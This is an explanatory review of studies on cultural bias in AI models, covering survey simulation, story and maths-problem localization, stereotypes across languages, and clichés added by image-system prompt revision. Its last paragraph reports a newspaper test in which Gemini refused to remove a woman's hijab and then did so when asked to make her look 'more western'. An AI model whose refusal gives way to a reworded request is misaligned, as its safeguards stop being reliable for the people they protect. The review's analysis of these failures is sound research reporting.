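*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports much larger distortions. In the US General Social Survey, people's political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles. In the models' simulated answers, political views appeared to explain 60 to 69 percent. For confidence in banks, the share was about 1.5 percent among real people and up to 67 percent in one model's answers. Models also overstated the influence of demographics on answers to World Values Survey questions.

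A model can get a high share, however, by widening the gap between groups, by making the members of each group too alike, or both. In the example with two groups, membership explains 4 percent of the variation among the six real answers but all of the variation among the best guesses of 5 and 6, even though the gap between the groups is the same.

### What happened in conversation

When an invented conversation replaced the profile, the homogenization rate fell in all seven models, from an average of 66.2 percent to 43.8 percent. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 80.8 to 32.4 percent. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a short list of attributes leads the model to retrieve a group prototype, while a conversation surrounds the same facts with details that point to an individual.

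But GPT-5.1's answers also became less accurate. Accuracy was 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones, compared with 0.584 when the model had no information about the user. This can happen if, for example, a user would answer 2, the group's typical answer is 5, and the model answers 9. Moving away from the group centroid lowers the homogenization rate, but 9 is further from the user's answer than 5 would have been.

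Qwen2.5 72B did better, with accuracy of 0.603 and 0.595 after the conversations, compared with 0.558 by default. It also stayed closer to the centroids than any other model, with a homogenization rate of 71.7 percent. Greater variety evidently did not come with a better fit to the user in these results.

A likely explanation is that GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each conversation from the respondent's profile, so it could add plausible details but no real evidence about the respondent's values. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. The real clerk may never have wondered about this, and even if he had, his question would reveal little about his confidence in elections.

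The instructions also differed. In the profile condition, the researchers asked for "precise, personalized responses", but after a conversation they told the model to adopt the user's perspective. This difference may explain some of the change.

Even GPT-5.1's move away from the centroid depends on the measure. It placed only about a third of users closer to the centroid than they really were, but on a separate measure, average distance, its answers were still closer to the centroid than people's own.

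The researchers also shortened the career conversations of 200 users to test whether length mattered. GPT-5.1's homogenization rate was 85.1 percent after one exchange and 80.5 percent after three, then dropped to 23.6 percent after five. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, from 61.6 to 36.6 percent, and Qwen2.5 72B's hardly changed. Users' first messages already contained 71 percent of the demographic terms, so extra demographic information probably didn't cause the later drop. The researchers think accumulated personal context more likely caused it, but other things also increase as a conversation gets longer.

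A check with 80 real conversations had similar results. Three of the four models tested gave answers further from the group centroids after a real conversation than with a profile. The researchers measured only that distance, so the check doesn't show whether the answers suited the users better.

A smaller experiment had the opposite result. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 the usual profile along with short statements about the user's values, such as scepticism about government, taken from that person's real survey answers. The model's homogenization rate rose from 81.4 to 93.3 percent. The researchers suspect that the model treated the statements as further signs of group membership, but they call the result preliminary. Still, adding personal facts to a prompt may not always make a model's answers more individual.

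### Whether the label causes the change

A model may change its answer after reading "Nigerian" simply because the prompt has changed. Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* using placebos, an idea from medicine. They gave some prompts cultural cues, such as a country, a name or a favourite food. They gave other prompts details that should make no difference, such as a house number, a favourite planet or a favourite programming language.

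Four models answered questions from four collections. Culture should have affected the answers to questions about etiquette and culturally dependent inferences, but not those about science and everyday ethics. Each model produced 270,000 answers across nine kinds of cue, with 30 cues of each kind and five wordings for each.

For all the models except GPT-4, the placebo details changed the answers about as much as the cultural cues did. Llama 3 changed as many as 15 of its 50 science answers when the researchers added a country or a food. Adding India changed 7 answers and adding biryani changed 14, although the researchers had chosen biryani to stand for India.

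Some of the explanations show how an irrelevant detail can change an answer. One question asked whether picking a neighbour's prized roses was acceptable. When the prompt described someone learning the programming language Groovy, Llama judged the sentence by its grammar and called it acceptable. With Java instead of Groovy, it treated the question as a moral one and gave the opposite answer.

GPT-4 behaved largely as expected, though its answers to the ethics questions were somewhat inconsistent. Mukherjee and colleagues note in their published abstract that a fair number of the supposedly neutral questions are culturally sensitive, which may explain some of the variation. The weaker models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the placebo effect may not be the same size in current systems.

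*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), a later comparison using GPT-4o and Claude, was more favourable to demographic prompting. Demographic details changed the models' ratings more systematically than placebo details did. But the placebo details still changed ratings substantially, sometimes more than the demographic ones did. A study of cultural prompting without a placebo may therefore attribute to culture a change that any extra sentence would have caused.

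The shuffling test by Zhong and colleagues partly addresses this objection. If the profile had only changed the answers at random, the answers would not have tracked real group membership so consistently. A placebo profile would have added a different check by showing how much the answers change when the profile contains nothing relevant.

### How much the test itself changes the answers

Survey scores can also depend on how the researcher presents the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed only the presentation, for instance by listing the options in reverse order or by asking for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries, which was 0.114 on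 a scale from 0 to 1.

The same researchers asked the models to answer from the perspective of each country. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt they optimized with real answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. By this measure, people in another country would be a better guide to a population's views than a model prompted to represent it.

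The ratio may overstate the problem because a national average tends to lie near the middle of a scale, while a model that has to choose one option often picks one further from the middle. Averages will then be closer to one another than to any single answer, even a typical one.

Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model had to favour one side, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou likewise found in *Break the Checkbox* that models matched cultures better when they didn't have to pick from fixed answers.

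Newer models have not removed the difficulty. Nguyen and Ahmad, whose twelve models include Claude Sonnet 4.6, calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

Noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) ÷ spread between models

The noise in one model's answers was larger than the differences between models (a ratio above 1) for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42 percent. Claude changed its answer about whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings. The ratio compares models with one another and not with national populations, so it can be high partly because the models resemble each other.

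The choice of survey can reverse a conclusion. Haslett and colleagues told Chinese and American models to answer as a Chinese or an American person. Results on the moral questionnaire suggested that models more readily adopt the persona of their developer's country. On World Values Survey questions, personas from the other country worked better on average.

Zhong and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 five times and got almost the same accuracy each time. They also found that leaving out questions did not change the ranking of the models. These checks make it unlikely that chance or the selection of questions produced the main result, but neither tested the effect of the profile prompt's wording.

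A single answer can also be hard to interpret. After one invented conversation with the Serbian clerk, Llama 3.1 8B chose the option for "a great deal" of confidence in elections, but in its explanation it rated the confidence as "None at all".

### Answering as a Korean speaker and answering in Korean

Surveys measure opinions, but people mostly ask chatbots for help. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (August 2026) tests how a cultural persona changes advice. The researchers took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online English forum and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

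For each of twelve other languages, the researchers compared two methods that developers might expect to give similar results. In the persona method, the model received the question in English and answered in English as, say, a native Korean speaker. In native-language generation, it received and answered the question in Korean, and they translated the answer into English.

One user complained that her boyfriend always responded to feedback with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When it wrote in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested saying that if he couldn't listen, "we're not solving anything".

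Across the twelve languages, the persona answers used more words associated with warmth and belonging but focused less on the other person's feelings. They also gave less practical help, such as planning what to say or anticipating how the other person might react.

In a separate task, the models chose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and a less direct approach such as mediation. They chose confrontation in 34.1 percent of cases for the original English questions, 32.3 percent with a persona and 28.8 percent in the other languages. Adding a persona therefore changed the choices less than changing the language did. The differences are modest, but confrontation remained more common with a persona than in the other languages when the researchers reworded the persona prompt and when they kept only the best translations.

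The comparison does not show that the Korean-language advice is closer to what Koreans would say, because the researchers did not collect advice from speakers of any of the languages. The Korean-language answers could also contain stereotypes. The dilemmas came from an English-language forum, so both methods adapted problems that Korean users might have described differently. The comparison does show, however, that a developer cannot use an English-speaking persona as a substitute for testing a chatbot in Korean.

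## How adapted text swaps surface details and narrows variety

When a model adapts an existing text for another culture, comparing the two versions shows what it changed. School maths problems suit this comparison because the arithmetic has to stay the same while the story can change. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, gave 60 English problems to Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model to act as an elementary school teacher in a given country, translate the problem into the students' language and make it fit their cultural context. The versions for India were in Hindi, Bengali and Punjabi, those for Pakistan in Urdu and Sindhi, and those for Italy in Italian and Sicilian. The prompt didn't say which details to change.

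### From Sharon to Carmela

In one of the original problems, the tooth fairy leaves Sharon $5.00 for her first lost tooth and smaller sums for the next five. In Claude's Sicilian version, Sharon becomes Carmela and the dollars become euros, but the tooth fairy, the custom of paying children for their teeth, and the amounts stay the same. Keeping the amounts makes little difference when dollars become euros, but five rupees would be worth only a few US cents.

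Suchdev and Lovato identified 309 details in the 60 problems, including names, foods, places and jobs. They then recorded what happened to each detail in its 21 versions (seven languages times three models), which made 6,489 records. Each record received one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | The detail stays the same | The tooth fairy is still a tooth fairy |
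| Localized | A locally familiar detail of the same kind replaces it | Sharon becomes Carmela |
| Generalized | A broader term replaces it | A bagel becomes bread (invented example) |
| Type changed | A different kind of detail replaces it | The symbol "$" becomes the word "euro" |
| Missing | The translation doesn't mention it | A shop's name disappears (invented example) |

The researchers did not judge whether substitutes were appropriate, so a "localized" detail may be poorly chosen. A second annotator labelled 15 percent of the records and agreed with the first annotator 91 percent of the time. Neither annotator knows Bengali, Italian or Sicilian, so they relied on Google Translate and colleagues for those languages.

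For each type of detail, the researchers then calculated a score:

Adaptation balance = share localized − share preserved

The score runs from −1, if the models always preserved a type of detail, to +1, if they always localized it. The models localized 95.7 percent of people's names and preserved 4.1 percent, which gives a score of 0.916. Currency names scored 0.943 and foods 0.786, while roles such as "student" scored −0.98 and life events such as weddings −0.895.

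Scores near zero are harder to interpret. Measurement units scored −0.062 because the models localized and preserved them about equally often. Cooking methods scored exactly zero because every case fell under one of the other three labels.

### Surface and deep culture

Suchdev and Lovato interpret these results using the educator Zaretta Hammond's distinction between surface and deep culture. Surface culture is what outsiders can easily observe, such as food, dress and names. Deep culture is the unspoken norms and worldviews that shape how people behave. The models mostly changed surface culture. In *The Intersection of Culture and Mathematics*, the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics in the United States warns teachers that activities based on names, food and festivities are a start, but not enough.

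The study's main example of a deeper assumption is the term "third-graders". The models kept it in every language, although Italian children attend "terza elementare" and Pakistani children "Class 3". The example is rather weak, since all three terms mean the third year of school. Google Translate might also turn "terza elementare" back into "third grade", which would hide a good adaptation.

Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) give clearer examples in *DIWALI*, where they had seven small open-weight models adapt American maths problems for India. In one problem, Billy sells DVDs to eight customers on a Tuesday. Llama 3.1 changed this to Rohan selling CDs on Diwali. The researchers point out that selling CDs has no meaningful connection to the festival. The model also had no need to change the day, since Indian shops open on Tuesdays too. This is a case of markedness, because the model replaced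 an ordinary working day with a festival when it made the seller Indian.

Another problem describes a contest to eat fruit roll-ups, which are flat sweets that come rolled up. Gemma 2 replaced them with laddoos, which are round Indian sweets, but kept the measurements. The adapted problem therefore describes one contestant's food as "two laddoos wide and 24 laddoos long", which no longer makes sense.

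Counting swaps can miss such failures. Sahoo and colleagues compiled 8,817 Indian cultural items and checked how many of each model's replacements were on the list. The smallest Llama model had the highest share of exact matches, at 93 percent. But when five Indian raters scored a sample of adaptations for cultural relevance, that model came last, with 0.75 out of 5. The best model averaged 2.68.

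### Different models, different substitutes

The three models that Suchdev and Lovato tested all made the same type of change in 62.5 percent of cases. They made the same type of change and used the same substitute in only 33.5 percent. For example, all three might replace "Sarah" for Italian students, but one might use Giulia, another Sofia and the third Chiara. The 33.5 percent also includes details that all three left unchanged, so the models used the same new substitute even less often.

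All three names suit an Italian classroom, so the disagreement isn't a mistake. But a teacher who switches chatbots also changes the people and places in the worksheets. Claude localized the most details, while GPT-4.1 preserved the most. Differences between models could add variety, but each model drew its substitutes from a narrow range.

### Measuring the loss of variety

The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which depends on how many different items a text uses and how evenly it uses them:

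H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of each item, and the sum runs over all items. If a set of problems uses eight names equally often, each has a share of one eighth and the entropy is 3 bits, compared with 1 bit for two names used equally often. Uneven use also lowers entropy. If one of eight names appears 65 percent of the time and the others 5 percent each, the entropy is about 1.9 bits.

Suchdev and Lovato translated the adapted versions back into English and compared their entropy, a measure of variety, with that of the English originals for each category of detail. Averaged across categories, variety fell in all 21 combinations of language and model, by between 0.06 and 0.30 bits. The loss was statistically clear in all but two, Gemini's Italian and Sicilian versions.

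Most categories changed little, but personal names lost 2.64 bits, about the same as going from 25 equally common names to four. The next largest loss was 0.59 bits, for life events. If all 26 categories count equally in the average, names account for about half of the overall loss.

A likely reason is that each prompt contained only one problem. When a prompt doesn't include the names already used, a model will tend to repeat the most typical ones. Each choice can be reasonable on its own, so a teacher who checks one problem at a time won't notice the repetition.

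Lower entropy isn't always harmful. Money terms lost about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi, but replacing several American terms with "rupees" may be just what a student needs. Losing variety in names is more of a concern, because names in South Asia often indicate religion, region or caste. A short list of typical names can leave out whole communities, which is flattening even if none of the names is a stereotype.

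### Eggs at Eid and taka in India

In some Urdu and Sindhi versions, an Easter egg hunt became an "egg search competition on Eid". The models replaced a Christian festival with a Muslim one but kept the activity, although egg hunts are not an Eid tradition. This is a factual error rather than a stereotype, since few people believe Muslims hunt for eggs. Choosing Eid at all comes closer to stereotyping, because the prompt gave only a country and a language, and some Pakistani students are Christians, for whom Easter would have been right.

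The second error is less certain. The Bengali prompt specified a teacher in India, but the models used "taka" in 77 of the 101 cases involving currency. Suchdev and Lovato take this to mean the currency of Bangladesh, and contrast it with the Hindi versions, which always used rupees. But Bengali speakers in India also call the rupee "taka", and the Bengali text on Indian banknotes uses the same word, so the count doesn't show how often the models used the wrong country's currency.

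One Bengali version also replaced a Western song with "Amar Sonar Bangla", the national anthem of Bangladesh. This points more directly to the wrong country, though Rabindranath Tagore wrote the song decades before Bangladesh existed and many Indian Bengalis know it. Where a model did place Indian students in Bangladesh, it made a factual error and treated Bengali speakers as a single nationality.

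Suchdev and Lovato used one prompt and models from mid-2025. They did not test whether the adapted problems helped anyone learn, although an unfamiliar setting can make a problem harder to follow.

### When the whole text can change

Swapping surface details is a reasonable way to adapt a maths problem because the problem's structure has to stay the same. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) replaced the names, places, foods and currencies in 1,319 problems with placeholders to fill in for each region. A model can change much more in a recipe or a story.

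*Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) compared recipes that people and eight models had adapted for other countries. In the example from the title, people's versions of Moroccan couscous combined Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while the model's version used mostly Jamaican ones and kept little of the original. A cultural label can therefore lead a model to change too much as well as too little. People also changed recipes more when the two countries were culturally further apart, but the models generally did not.

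Stories give a model even more freedom. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a model can adapt a story to a culture. In templated localization, the model inserts local names and objects into a generic story. In holistic localization, the culture also shapes the plot, themes and values. To find out which was more common, they had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics for 193 nationalities.

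They trained a classifier to recognize the nationality from the text, which it did almost perfectly for GPT-4o mini. They then removed the words most strongly associated with each nationality. After they removed 9 to 17 percent of the vocabulary, depending on the model, the classifier did no better than chance. The phrase "there lived a young boy named" appeared in stories for all 193 nationalities, followed by names such as Liwei for China and Julien for France.

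This suggests templated localization but doesn't prove that the plots were the same. The researchers trained the classifier on complete stories, so it may have relied on names and places without learning to recognize differences in plot. The remaining text became more similar across nationalities, but the overlap was small. For GPT-4o mini, the average share of four-word sequences that two stories had in common rose from 1.6 to 2.1 percent.

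Bhatt and colleagues also report that the markers for 19 countries, mostly in the Global South, were offensive on average. This result probably depends on very few words, since fewer than 2 percent of any country's markers in GPT-4o mini's stories matched a known stereotype. Several of the highest averages could come from three people's ratings of a single word.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, provide more direct evidence about plot. They had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries and read some of them closely. In most, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organizing a community event. Norwegian stories add fjords and forest spirits. In a story for Ghana, young people absorbed in their smartphones forget the old ways until the main character organizes a festival.

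These stories tone down real conflicts and contain almost no romance. The prompt's wording ("a potential Norwegian story", for example) may have encouraged national symbols, but it doesn't explain why the plots were so similar. A reader in Accra who saw only the Ghanaian story couldn't tell that the Norwegian one was much the same.

### What Indian readers noticed

In *TALES* (Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), 108 people from 71 places in India judged stories set in places they knew well. Each person read five stories by different models, in English or an Indian language, and marked anything that seemed wrong. They found at least one problem in 88 percent of the 540 stories, and an average of 5.4 problems per story.

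The 88 percent includes language mistakes and faulty logic as well as cultural problems. Language mistakes were the most common problem in the non-English stories, while the English stories most often had cultural inaccuracies, at about 0.8 per story. Each story had only one reader, and the researchers had trained the readers to look for problems.

In an earlier round, 24 other participants had read stories by GPT-4, and their comments help to separate three kinds of failure:

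- **Factual error:** Stalls near the Golden Temple, a Sikh holy site in Amritsar, sold chicken. This would violate religious custom.
- **Flattening:** A story set in Kolkata called the decorative art at a wedding "rangoli", a term used across India, instead of the local "alpana".
- **Stereotype:** A story called filter coffee "a staple in every South Indian household". One participant replied that many South Indians prefer tea.

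Checking facts would catch the chicken but might miss the coffee, since many South Indians do drink it. The problem is the word "every".

Missing knowledge explains only some of the failures, because a model can evidently answer a question about a fact correctly and still get that fact wrong in a story. When Bhagat and colleagues turned the readers' comments into questions, the models answered 77 percent correctly in English and 60 percent in Indian languages.

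A model can avoid cultural mistakes by leaving culture out. Llama 3.3 had the fewest problems per story, but also the fewest cultural details, with 46 on average. A model can also lower its error rate without being vague. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 87 details and misrepresented 4.5 percent of them, compared with 8.6 percent for Llama. Readers also found Gemini's stories the most relatable.

Writing in a local language doesn't automatically add local detail either. The stories in Indian languages contained fewer cultural details than the English ones. In *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) reports that prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced stories less faithful to three Indian storytelling traditions than English prompts did. But Rathore used a language model built mainly for English to compare the stories with English translations of the traditional texts, so the difference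 in language could account for much of that result.

### Stereotypes that change with the language

Some stereotypes become visible only across many stories. A model that keeps making Jewish characters bankers is repeating an old prejudice, but a single story with a Jewish banker isn't enough to show that. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in about 650,000 short stories written by 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and left the others open. Three language models then extracted those other attributes from the story.

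The researchers measured how strongly a fixed attribute, a, was associated with another attribute, b:

Lift = share of characters with b among those with a ÷ share of characters with b overall

If 10 percent of all characters work in finance but 30 percent of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, which left 1,580. They then asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether these associations reinforced harmful stereotypes.

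By these ratings, about 15 percent of the associations were harmful. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful ones, and more capable models did no better. Twelve models associated Jewish characters with financial professions, and all 23 associated non-binary characters with the arts.

The stereotypes also changed with the language. For a typical model, about half of the harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. English stories often portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while French, Italian and Dutch stories shared many harmful associations. A developer who tests only in English would miss many of the stereotypes that users of other languages see.

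The raters' background limits what we can conclude from the 15 percent figure. Nearly 90 percent of them were White, and all lived in Britain. Le Jeune and colleagues expect that the raters missed some stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, and therefore treat their counts as minimums. The raters may also have objected to some associations that local readers would consider harmless.

Instructions that forbade stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations, but instructions that asked for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

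## How image systems reduce a culture to a few visual signs

A story can mention a living room without describing the furniture, but an image has to show a particular sofa, wall and window. When a user asks for "a living room in Mexico", the system has to choose those details. In many commercial products, a language model first adds some of them by rewriting the request as a longer description, a step known as prompt revision. An image model then turns the description into a picture and fills in whatever the text leaves open. The user may ask for changes afterwards.

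A stereotype can enter at any of these steps, but the user normally sees only the finished picture. If a sombrero hangs on the living room wall, the revised text may have mentioned it, or the image model may have added it because its training pictures of Mexico contained so many. Developers need to know which, since retraining the image model won't remove a sombrero that the text mentions.

### What prompt revision adds

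*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines this step in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. All three return the revised prompt to developers who connect to them directly, but not to people who use them through a website. The researchers had also planned to test xAI's system, but it stopped returning revised prompts around March 2026.

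Some of the additions have little to do with the request. When the researchers asked for an opposition politician in Australia, DALL-E 3's revision put the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. For a person doing sports in Egypt, it described a run along the Nile with the pyramids behind. For a lawyer in Finland, GPT-Image added snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag. These examples are probably not unusual, because the researchers selected them at random.

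DALL-E 3 also added details to requests that named no country. It revised "a family" to describe a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. The request hadn't asked for that mixture, but it added variety, unlike the pyramids DALL-E 3 added for the Egyptian runner.

To test this, the researchers wrote 280 short descriptions of everyday situations, with 20 in each of 14 areas such as housing, work and politics. They first sent each description in English without naming a place. Then they named a place and translated the prompt into a language people use there. They did this for 31 pairs of language and place, covering 15 languages. Switzerland, for example, appears in German, French and Italian. Each system received 8,960 prompts.

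DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of the political prompts about mainland China but fewer than 17 percent of those about English-speaking countries. Imagen 4 produced an image for every prompt.

### Measuring the revised text

The first measure concerns markedness. It shows how far the revised prompt for a place departs from the revised prompt for the same situation without a place:

Contextual markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

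The vectors e₀ and e₁ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the revised prompts without and with the place, respectively. Their cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity is 0.75, markedness is 0.25. The researchers averaged markedness over all the situations for each place.

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom and then Germany. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were close to that. The comparison slightly favours the US and UK because their prompts were in English, as were the prompts that named no place. Language can't be the whole explanation, since Germany came next without that advantage.

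High markedness isn't a fault in itself, because a living room in Mexico should look different from one in Ohio. The second measure therefore asks whether a system keeps adding the same few things, whatever the situation. It looks only at words that revision added, after removing the names of countries, cities and landmarks. Each word gets a score that is high if the system often adds it for one place and rarely for others. The measure then combines two shares:

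Prevalence = number of words in V with a score above τ ÷ |V|

Spread = number of prompts in P to which revision added at least one word from T ÷ |P|

Cultural flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

V is the set of different words the system added for a place, and |V| is its size. The threshold τ separates the top quarter of that system's scores from the rest. T contains the ten highest-scoring words for the place, and P is the set of prompts. If a fifth of the added words are distinctive and nine in ten prompts contain one of the top ten, flattening is (0.2 + 0.9) ÷ 2, or 0.55.

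The most flattened places were Switzerland and the Nordic countries, all rich and European. Only 15 to 22 percent of the words added for them were distinctive, but 77 to 96 percent of the prompts contained at least one of the top ten. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores. Flattening in these systems therefore doesn't simply divide Western from non-Western countries, although the study's abstract tends to present it that way.

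The ranking also depends on the formula. Urman and colleagues say that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but a simple average can be high because of spread alone. With a geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two shares, the place in the example would score 0.42 instead of 0.55. It would then rank below a place with 0.5 on both shares, which scores 0.5 under either formula. Still, a system that adds snow or pine trees to nearly every Finnish scene is flattening Finland in the ordinary sense of the word.

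The researchers listed each system's ten most distinctive words for every place. These words appear in all three lists:

| Place (language of the prompt) | Words in all three systems' top ten |
|---|---|
| United States (English) | suburban |
| United Kingdom (English) | union, jack, decker, telephone |
| Finland (Finnish) | snow, snowy, winter, pine, forest, nordic, scandinavian |
| Mexico (Spanish) | papel, picado, tacos, colonial |
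| Egypt (Arabic) | pyramid, palm, desert |
| India (English) | kurta, sari, saree, rickshaw, marigold |

The researchers say image systems reduce Mexico to sombreros, mariachi, cactus and tacos. This fits DALL-E 3 better than GPT-Image, whose top ten terms for Mexico include neither "sombrero" nor "mariachi". GPT-Image's pictures more often featured murals and painted talavera pottery. They are more tasteful, but they still show Mexico decorated for a celebration, with the cut-paper hangings called *papel picado*.

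DALL-E 3 used clichés for the United States too, adding eagles, picket fences and baseball. But the three systems' additions for the United States had little in common and were less likely to appear regardless of the image's subject.

### From the revised text to the picture

In the three commercial systems, between 33 and 46 percent of the features that were distinctive of a place in the images were already distinctive in the revised prompts. This overlap doesn't prove that revision caused those features, because the image model might have drawn snow, for example, even if the revised prompt hadn't mentioned it.

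The researchers therefore ran an experiment with two open image models that have no revision step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. Each model drew the same scene twice, once from the original prompt and once from GPT-Image's revision of it. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, described every picture, and the researchers checked which words became more common with the revised prompts. This part of the study covered English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, with about 270 pairs of pictures for each model in each country.

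Some of the changes for Flux were large:

| Country | Word in the description | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| United Kingdom | rain | 0% | 8.8% |
| Australia | desert | 0% | 14.3% |
| United States | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India | kurta | 7.8% | 16.7% |

A British flag appeared in two out of five pictures of everyday British life when Flux received the revised text, compared with about one in nine when Flux received the user's own words. Since the image model was the same in both conditions, the revised text must have caused the difference.

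India was a partial exception. Flux drew bindis (marks some Indian women wear on their foreheads) and dhotis (traditional wrapped garments) even from the original prompts. Revision added others, such as marigolds, rangoli (patterns of coloured powder) and the Taj Mahal. With SDXL, markedness for India was already high, and revision did not significantly increase it. Fixing only the revision step would therefore leave many Indian clichés in place.

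The experiment's overall scores are harder to interpret than the individual words. For all four countries, the revised prompts moved Flux's pictures further from those made with prompts that named no place. The median increase was largest for the United States, at 0.084, yet Flux's flattening score for that country barely changed. Part of the increase may be due to the revised prompts being longer and more detailed. A control revision that added detail but no reference to culture would have separated the effect of detail from the effect of culture.

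The researchers used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, for the revisions, partly to save money, and a larger one might choose different details. All four countries in the main experiment use English, but a smaller test on Switzerland suggests that the effect isn't confined to English-speaking countries. There, changing only the language of the prompt introduced ordinary words such as "billboard" and "stovetop", while revision introduced "fondue" and "lederhosen".

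The user also named the place in all of these prompts. Someone who asks for a living room in Mexico presumably wants it to look Mexican, even if not in every detail. The study doesn't show what a system would draw if Ngozi asked for a living room and her name were the only clue to her culture.

### Editing an existing picture

Editing should be a safer way to adapt a picture, since the original already fixes most of the scene. People who adapt films and advertisements routinely make such edits. In the Japanese version of Pixar's *Inside Out*, the child is disgusted by green pepper instead of broccoli. Khanuja, Ramamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?*, call this image transcreation, which means changing a picture to suit another culture while keeping its purpose.

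Researchers tried three ways to adapt pictures to a country's culture automatically. The simplest was to tell an image-editing model to make a picture culturally relevant to the country. In the second, one model described the picture, GPT-3.5 adapted the description, and an image-editing model edited the picture, guided by the new description. The third used the adapted description to search for an existing photograph from the country. People from seven countries rated the results for about 580 pictures, each showing a single thing such as a food or an animal.

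The simplest method often changed nothing or added the colours of the country's flag to the picture. On a counting worksheet meant for Japan, it turned the cherries the red of the Japanese flag. A flag identifies the country, but the new colour doesn't reflect any difference in the cherries people eat there.

Adding a language model helped because it could suggest replacing one food with another. This step was similar to prompt revision, so revising prompts doesn't necessarily make pictures more stereotyped. But even the best method for each country succeeded with only 5 percent of the pictures for Nigeria and 30 percent for Japan. A picture counted as a success if it changed visibly, kept the same kind of subject and looked more relevant to the country than before. These were early systems, and current editors follow instructions much better.

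*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five newer open models on generating and editing images for China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States. When a prompt named no country, the pictures most resembled those for the United States, with a similarity of 0.892 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pictures for China and South Korea were almost as similar to each other, at 0.888. The models also gave American scenes a modern look, while houses, landmarks and religious rituals in most of the other countries tended to look traditional.

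In the editing test, the models edited a picture to represent something in a given country, such as a modern house in Nigeria, applying the same instruction five times, each time to the previous result. Seventeen people rated pictures of their own country for image quality and cultural representation. For Nigeria, the combined score averaged over the five models fell by about 55 percent between the original and the fifth edit. CLIPScore, a common automatic measure of how well a picture matches its text, rose slightly over the same edits, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the pictures were improving.

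*Exposing Blindspots* attributes the decline to cultural detail being gradually lost. But the score for the United States fell by about 54 percent, nearly as much as Nigeria's, although the models handle American scenes best. Repeated editing probably damaged the pictures in general, and because the score combines image quality with cultural representation, it can't show how much of the loss was cultural. Stable Diffusion 3.5's scores barely fell, but it also changed the pictures least.

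A third test provides better evidence of stereotyping. The researchers asked two editing models to transform a picture into, for example, "the Nigerian style". The models kept the composition and added flags, changed the colours or inserted generic props. They tended to turn pictures into drawings or paintings for countries other than the United States, while American versions still looked like photographs. This is a clear case of markedness, because the images presented American culture as ordinary life and other cultures as folklore.

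The same study also faults the image editors for often keeping people's original skin tone when the target was an African or Asian country. This criticism is less convincing because the test was meant to preserve the person's identity, and an editor that darkens someone's skin to make a picture "Nigerian" would also be stereotyping.

### Asking for a "more western" look

A user's request can also lead an image system to make a person look more like someone from the default culture. In October 2026, the Guardian asked four chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), Gemini first refused on the grounds that it couldn't alter someone's appearance without their consent. When the newspaper asked it to make her look more "western", it produced a picture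 of her without the hijab. Claude, which doesn't edit images, responded that it would not make such a change.

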